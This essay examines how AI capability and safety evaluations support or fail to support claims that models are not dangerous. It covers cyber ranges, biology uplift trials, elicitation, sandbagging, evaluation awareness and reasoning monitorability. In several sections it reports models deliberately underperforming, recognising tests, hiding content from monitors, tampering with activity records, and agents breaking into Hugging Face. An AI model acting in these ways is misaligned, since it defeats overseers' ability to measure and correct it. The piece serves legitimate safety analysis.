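AISI has responded by building harder tests. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks where an AI agent must find its own way from a starting point to a goal deep inside. They are closer to a real attack than capture-the-flag exercises because the agent has to link many steps together. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for two earlier ranges, and AISI published results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026.

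| Range | What it simulates | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

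Until April, no model had completed the test called The Last Ones. No model had passed Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on an industrial control system, until a newer version of Mythos Preview did. A developer that had earlier claimed Mythos Preview could not attack such a system would then have had to withdraw the claim, even though the model's name had not changed.

The designers of the earlier ranges deliberately left a way in for the models to find, but the designers of Zero Energy did not. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover an attack path by itself in a network designed to be secure.

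The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n limit. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 out of 11, the figure is 76 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If Sol also had twelve attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22 per cent despite its failures, so the newer models were much better even at these limits.

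The low cost matters as much as the success rate. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost an attacker less than $17,000. Even a model that succeeded only 3 per cent of the time would be very likely to get in at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody interrupted them.

The tests had limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI gives its public versions. The network had no active defenders to spot the intruder and shut it out, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These limits are good reasons not to conclude that either model could break into any well-run company. They do little to support the argument that a model is incapable of harm, because that argument is supposed to hold even without safeguards.

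The absence of defenders may have made the biggest difference. Irregular, the company that built the exercises in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems, also tested GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent both on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85. But it scored 52 per cent on evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51, so an alert security team might still have caught it.

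Irregular also found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI saw the same model break into a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were tougher, or if its testers gave the model less time or less initial access. But a reader who had only Irregular's sentence could easily have wrongly concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not break into hardened networks.

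Sol's failure on Zero Energy looks like the evidence an inability argument requires, a true negative on a realistic and difficult test. But Sol was an older model that AISI included as a control. By the time AISI published the result, OpenAI had already replaced Sol with two models that passed, so the result could no longer be used to judge the danger from OpenAI's best model.

The result also did not show that Sol was harmless. In July, agents based on Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because a model's failure on a hard test reveals very little about whether it can carry out easier ones, while failure on an easy test is some evidence that it would fail a hard one.

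Feakins and colleagues point out that in conventional engineering, engineers use a safety case and keep it up to date from the start of development until the owner retires the system. For an AI company, that would mean testing each important new version before relying on any result from the last one. If a range takes five months to build and the first models tested on it succeed, the testers also need to start building the next one before they know whether the current one is hard enough.

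### What result would have changed the verdict

Even when a company runs suitable tests, its report may not explain how the results support its verdict. Luca Righetti raised this problem in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), which examined OpenAI's conclusion that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Righetti pointed out that the model did at least as well as experts on one test of laboratory protocols, and that OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison on another test. The results did not clearly support OpenAI's conclusion, although they did not show that o1-preview was dangerous either.

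Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, extended the complaint to the main American developers in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests in its report, but OpenAI still judged it below the dangerous level. The company did not explain why or say what results would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was worse than an expert or that even an expert's knowledge would be safe to share.

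If a company would call its model safe whatever the scores were, it would give that verdict whether or not the model was dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the verdict therefore doesn't change the odds that the model is dangerous. The scores may still be informative, but only to a reader who knows enough about the tests to interpret them without the company's help.

Developers can answer that their verdicts change. OpenAI had rated Sol and its earlier models below its highest level of danger for hacking, but in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule that level out for Astra. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the conclusions are fixed in advance, but it doesn't show how close Sol had come to that level or what score would have changed its rating.

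Developers also argue that no single score should decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic acted on this view when Opus 4.6 exceeded the limit on one research test and the company relied on other evidence. Goemans and colleagues partly support this view. They avoid a numerical limit on overall risk because nobody can yet reliably calculate that risk from test results, and a number would make the argument look more rigorous than it is. But they still want a pass mark for each set of tasks, tied to how well real people perform. A company can use judgement and still write down beforehand which results would count against its argument.

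Secrecy is a harder problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In biology, a detailed account of what a model got right might also help someone build a weapon. These are good reasons to withhold training methods and test questions, but they don't apply to most pass marks, because a rival learns almost nothing from being told that 60 per cent on a named test would have changed the verdict.

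METR partly made up for the missing evidence by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had also secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on material Anthropic had removed. Readers could therefore tell which conclusions relied on evidence they could not check.

Anthropic's own account of outside testing is less helpful. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described METR's findings as "consistent with" its view that the model's effect on the pace of AI research was in line with existing trends. A reader would also need to know what findings would have contradicted that view. METR came closer to what the critics want in its short June report on Mythos 5, by stating outright that the tests had failed to set an upper limit and that harder ones would be needed.

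## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

In biology, AI models beat human experts on tests of knowledge well before anyone had shown that they could help a person make a weapon. The Virology Capabilities Test pairs images with lists of statements, and in its hardest form an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Experts average 22.1 per cent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company had already declared the test saturated in May 2025, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts.

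A developer can accept these scores and still argue that its model is not yet dangerous. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as facts, and many of the facts are already on the internet. On this view, a model adds little danger if it provides little uplift, however well it answers questions. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

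### How a trial works

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and divide them at random into two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same time and the internet, but only one gets the model, usually with its safeguards removed so that refusals don't hide its ability. Graders then mark the work, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers calculate

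uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The developer sets in advance the highest value of this ratio at which it will still call the model safe. The research institute RAND published an early study in 2024. Like most such studies at the time, it tested work on paper rather than in a laboratory.

The result depends on what the comparison group can use. Anthropic measures success against the tools available in 2023, when it first published its safety policy. If it compared each model with the one before, every new model might seem to add only a little, even as the total help grew.

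### Claude Opus 4 and the written plan

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes a small trial with novices. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
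| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

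That caution was justified, because a ratio from such small groups is very uncertain. If the 13 points are the standard deviation within each group of about nine people, the 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are the 95 per cent margin of error on each average, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include the limit of 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was below it.

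No model could have reached the upper limit, an uplift of 5. The internet group scored 25 per cent, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have had an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Anthropic called written trials much weaker stand-ins for the real world, since they leave out hands-on skill and access to materials. About a month after Opus 4 came out, it was one of the models in a far larger trial that included laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks of four-hour sessions to work through five tasks. Together the tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless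 virus. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI models. After that, 77 of them could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

The main measure was how many people finished all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio was 0.79, so if anything the people with models did slightly worse.

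The models may still have helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to succeed. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

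A non-significant result from such a trial is only weak evidence that the models don't help. The trial would produce one about 64 per cent of the time if the models doubled the odds of success, and about 95 per cent of the time if they had no effect. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should still give the doubling a 40 per cent chance.

Other results from the same trial favour the models. With AI, 69 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent without, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They also analysed all five tasks together and estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis after the main measure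 had produced so few successes, so it deserves less weight than one planned from the start. But it uses much more of the data, and it makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled a novice's success.

Whether an uplift of 1.4 is tolerable depends on how many people try and how often they would succeed without the model. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 per cent. If the model multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, that figure rises to 13 per cent, which is a large increase for something that could kill millions. If only two groups ever try, the same uplift adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. A trial also can't measure whether the model persuades more people that the attempt is worth making.

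### Why high test scores helped novices so little

Hong and colleagues chose the models for the laboratory trial partly because they did very well on biology tests. They suggest that such tests overstate the help a novice gets because experts write the questions. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer. The models often gave the novices good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful lab technique.

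The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of those with access to AI never uploaded an image. Yet participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

It is hard to say whether the trial made success easier or harder than it would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues made the work easier by supplying a working laboratory, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to join the steps into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the rules forbade. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

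### Trials with experts

Trials with novices won't show a model's full effect if people need expertise to use it well. In chemistry trials of Claude Mythos 5, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model helped users more if they already knew more. Anthropic therefore runs separate trials with trained scientists. In one, people with PhD-level expertise write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains.

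| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures (of 18) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 | – |

The figures down to Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model. Three months later, the company gave slightly different figures for Opus 4.5, 0.61 and 5.6. The changing time limits make the trend hard to interpret, and Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology than the model it replaced.

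Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important warning about Opus 4.5. The uplift was 1.97, and the company concluded that the model was below its threshold for substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme, but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would like.

For Opus 4.6 it lowered the limit on failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which lets a model improve much further before it sets off the warning. Anthropic had said in November that it might revise the limits, and its reason was sensible: even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Opus 4.6, at 6.6 failures, would have passed under either rule. But some arithmetic shows how much the change could matter for a later model. If each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others, the share of protocols with no failure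 at all is

(1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸

If protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures, about 1 in 3,700 would have none. At an average of 4.5 it would be 1 in 180, and at 1.8 it would be 1 in 7. Real failures probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, which would make failure-free protocols more common than this. A limit on the average can therefore still allow many people to write a protocol without a critical failure.

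Anthropic also asked 20 molecular biologists with PhDs to design new biological workflows. Those with Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as those without, but expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. The model had already exceeded the limits on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on these trials and on interviews in which experts probed the model for dangerous help. It judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold for state programmes but warned that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing".

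### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic used two thresholds for the Mythos models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and its successors as having reached CB-1, so it now relies on safeguards for known weapons and can argue that a model lacks the dangerous capability only in the case of new ones.

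The best evidence against it came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. All six teams had access to Mythos 5, and two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

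With only six teams, the result could be luck. If specialist knowledge made no difference, two or more of the non-specialist teams would beat every specialist team one time in five by chance, and only somewhat less often if specialists had a small advantage. The trial also had no group working without the model, so the time saved depends on the graders' estimate. Still, Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test. It placed Mythos 5 below the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but thought the model might already replace world-class experts "in a few areas".

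The different kinds of evidence bear on different threats:

| Threat | Most relevant evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Novices making a known weapon | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues; Opus 4 planning trial | Models from 2025; few successes or few people |
| Trained biologists making a known weapon | Virology Capabilities Test; expert protocol trial | No laboratory work |
| A well-resourced team developing a new weapon | Creative biology trial; team exercises with Mythos models | Few teams; graders judge ideas that nobody has tried out |

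The laboratory trial tested novices, so a company cannot fairly use it to answer concerns about new weapons, because a state-funded team would not hire novices. A high virology score suggests that a model would be useful to someone who can already grow a virus, but it doesn't show that a beginner could grow one. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

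### Old results and small panels

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Their participants had mostly used models two or three generations older than Opus 4.6. The trial can still help explain how novices work with models, but a developer could not use it to show that a model released after the trial ended is not dangerous.

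Companies' own trials are quicker, though they too take time to arrange. Anthropic ran the expert trials of Opus 4.6 on an earlier version of the model, and inferred from automated tests that the finished version was about as capable. Automated tests are a reasonable check on the model's knowledge, but not on how well it works with a person. For Mythos 5, the company expected the earlier and finished versions to be similar but did not compare them directly.

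Speed also limits how many experts a company can consult. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. But it noted that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three judged the model's help with chemical weapons. It also objected that Anthropic had reported no independent check of the CB-2 conclusion, although outsiders had tested the model for other dangers.

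### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

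The feasibility scores are the strongest part of this case. The participants' opinions are weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of how much a model helps. In the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced of its help.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes the related criticism that when a company has only one final threshold, any missing piece of evidence counts in favour of "not crossed". For CB-2, that means a model can improve at almost everything and stay below the threshold as long as its plans have one serious weakness.

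Mowshowitz's larger worry is that someone will find a way around the remaining weaknesses and the danger will then rise suddenly. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." A defender of the trials could reply that they record partial progress, such as the number of critical failures, which should fall before anyone produces a workable plan. That would give some warning if the model itself improved gradually, but none if users found a better way to make the same model check its own work a month after the trial.

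## Whether a test shows everything the model can do

If a model breaks into a practice network, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. A test score is therefore a lower limit on ability, unless the model cheated or had already seen the answers. An inability argument requires an upper limit, so the developer has to show that the model's true ability is not much higher than its score.

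A model may be able to do more than it did in a test. The testers may not have found the best way to use it, or the model may have done worse on purpose. It may also have recognised the test and behaved differently from how it would in real use.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make, by prompting, tools or further training, to get a model to show its full ability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much this effort can matter. They collected published results on ways of improving a finished model and asked how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement:

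compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute that went into the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train an unimproved model to the same score. In one case, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The model then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

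| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Having copies of it work as agents | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

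Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would. Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods improve sixfold each year, and at that rate a fivefold gain equals about 11 months of progress. But each technique helped mainly with certain kinds of task. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure.

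The figures are also old. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before anyone tests them, so a model tested in 2026 already has much of this gain. Run-time compute still makes a large difference, though. In early 2026, AISI researchers let models generate 100 million tokens instead of 10 million while attacking simulated networks. The models did up to 59 per cent better, the gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the models needed no special skill.

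Outside testers rarely have time to find such a limit. METR (2026) had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, while an attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

Like Buhl and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues recommended a buffer for later improvements, with protective measures starting below the level of ability known to be dangerous. This works if the improvements are gradual and the developer can estimate their size. Combinations of techniques are harder to allow for. If two techniques that each gave a fivefold gain combined perfectly, the total gain would be 25-fold, and a fivefold buffer would be much too small. Davidson and colleagues could not tell how well techniques combine. A developer also can't use a saturated test to measure how far a model is from the danger level.

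### Sandbagging and password-locked models

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This is hard to study in an ordinary model because nobody knows its true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide abilities the researchers already knew about. A password-locked model does its best when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers can then try to recover the hidden ability without the password, knowing how much there is to recover.

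Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully recover an ability locked behind a password. Training a model on one locked ability could also bring out others, even ones locked with a different password. These results are a good reason to fine-tune a model before concluding from a failed test that it lacks an ability.

The method is less reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them. A developer can use reinforcement learning instead, but that needs some successes to reward. If a model gets a task right once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 attempts will produce no successes.

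Researchers have since looked for other ways to recover hidden abilities. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) proposed adding small random changes to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but it may improve a sandbagging one by disrupting whatever holds it back. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared this method with several others on models that hid their abilities in two different ways. Some were password-locked. Others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted their internal processing on the hidden subject. For the version of the Mistral model trained to follow instructions, the accuracy each method recovered was:

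| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 51% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 50% | 25% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (better of two versions) | 21% | 34% |
| Changing how attention heads work together | 52% | 39% |

Fine-tuning recovered little of the password-locked model's ability, although it had worked well in 2024. Putting five examples in the prompt worked much better. On the circuit-broken model, fine-tuning worked better than the examples. A tester who had tried only one of these methods would have badly underestimated one of the models.

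Some evidence about fine-tuning is more encouraging. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven password-locked models and found that a new method, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, recovered hidden abilities about as well as fine-tuning. On models that another group had released for such experiments, the new method recovered 99 per cent of the hidden ability in one case but only 44 per cent in another. Results seem to depend heavily on the model and on how carefully researchers carry out the training.

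In December 2025 AISI published an "auditing game" that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably work out which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it is a poor way to catch a sandbagger. It is still useful for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know how able the model is, whatever the reason for its low first score.

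In all these experiments, somebody knew the model's true ability and could see when elicitation was complete. A developer testing a new model lacks that knowledge, so if training raises the score by ten points, the developer cannot tell whether another week's work would raise it by ten more.

A separate question is whether models sandbag without anyone training them to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings from 2025, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but that AISI had no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. That finding depends on what counts as spontaneous. In an earlier experiment, which the noise-injection researchers adapted, several leading models, including Claude Opus 3, underperformed after only reading documents that gave them a reason to, although nobody had given them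 a goal.

A capability test understates what a model can do whether the model consciously sandbags or just isn't motivated to try hard. Mowshowitz thinks developers will probably catch conscious sandbagging over time but are less likely to catch a lack of motivation, which he believes already occurs to some extent.

### Training a model to do its worst

A developer can train a model to be as dangerous as possible and then test it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Once a company publishes weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals or add skills. A test of the model as released would have missed much of the danger.

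OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent to solve capture-the-flag exercises. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. It might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

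This is much better evidence than a failed test on an unmodified model, because the developer has done what an attacker would do, with more expertise and computing power than most attackers have. But the comparison is only as reliable as the rating of o3, which, as Stein-Perlman complained, OpenAI had not properly explained.

The method also becomes riskier as models improve. To find out how dangerous a strong model could become, the developer has to build the dangerous version and run it, probably with its safeguards off. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this general kind. Testing this way added little risk for a model the size of gpt-oss, which OpenAI intended to give away. Before testing its most capable internal model this way, a developer would need to trust the sandbox.

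### Evaluation awareness

Even a model that tries its hardest on every task may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

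A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may do either without changing its behaviour. But if its suspicion does change its behaviour, tests could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, about four of the other 40 will show misbehaviour. The testers will measure a rate of 0.4 per cent, a twenty-fifth of the real rate. If they make only 100 runs, they will probably see no misbehaviour.

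The 96 per cent figure would be less worrying if the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, because its behaviour in tests would then be typical. The important figure is the difference between the two rates, which a developer can measure only by looking at real use as well. But a model that suspects tests everywhere may attack real systems because it believes they are part of an exercise. Anthropic at first gave this explanation for its own models' break-ins.

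Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens tests of behaviour more directly than tests of ability. People usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam, and a model may too. To sandbag, or deliberately underperform, a model needs a reason to fail as well as the knowledge that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness weakens the inability argument mainly when a developer uses good behaviour in tests as evidence that the model is not sandbagging.

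METR (2026) thought that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. This was its main disagreement with Anthropic's case that the model was unlikely to commit sabotage. In its later risk report, Anthropic held that awareness only partly undermines such assessments. Mowshowitz replied that it could undermine them considerably, most of all if the model were dangerous.

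Mowshowitz saw value in a trial period of internal use, as long as the company monitors it properly. Real work is less likely to look like a test to the model. But evidence from internal use, like evidence from public use, comes too late to inform the decision to start that use.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model plans to fail a test, it may write the plan down. Testers can search its written reasoning, or "chain of thought", for signs that the model knew an answer and withheld it, or guessed that it was being tested. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that future training might make it less useful.

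Their warning has proved justified. AISI tested how hard a problem models could solve without writing out any working. The earlier models it tested could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. 凤凰网科技 also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less.

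*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the change to ordinary progress, such as better pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can add to the problem by giving models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent, although it has called monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases.

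Reading a model's reasoning still works best when a harmful act needs a long plan. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the company's monitoring, but they reasoned about it openly, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. An incriminating sentence is therefore important evidence, but finding none is less reassuring than it was in 2025, especially for short tasks that a model can now do without writing out its reasoning.

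### Asking the developer for assurances

Outside testers cannot see how a company trained its model, so they may have to ask. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a checklist of assurances from OpenAI about facts that METR's conclusions depended on but its tests could not establish. These included whether the model had important abilities or features that the tests would miss, and whether its training might have made its written reasoning misleading. OpenAI's answers let METR draw firmer conclusions than it could from scores alone.

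A year later METR relied even more on what developers told it. It based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own.

Assurances give an outsider knowledge that no short test could provide, and a company can later be held to a specific written answer. They fail if the company lies or is mistaken. For example, if a developer grades a model on its written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns good grades, regardless of what it is actually doing. Mowshowitz lists among the problems in Anthropic's August 2026 report that the company exposed its models' reasoning to such pressure "quite a lot". Staff who did not know about this could have sincerely given METR a false assurance.

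Even the companies cannot reliably answer some questions. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from METR's published study of AI research had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

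### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 depends heavily on its first claim, that Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to evaluate models and limit their harm.

The evidence comes mostly from tests of the skills a model would need to hide serious misalignment. The models did poorly at complex reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic therefore argues that serious hidden misalignment would have left traces. It has found none in these models or their predecessors, so it considers such misalignment very unlikely.

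The second step is only as reliable as the first. If the models can hide their intentions well, a clean record is as weak as evidence of safety as good behaviour is in Bostrom's argument about confined AIs.

Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true, but objected that the evidence came from evaluations, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test of them and fail it on purpose. Anthropic also had some evidence from inside the models, which he found partly reassuring because it does not depend on how a model behaves when tested.

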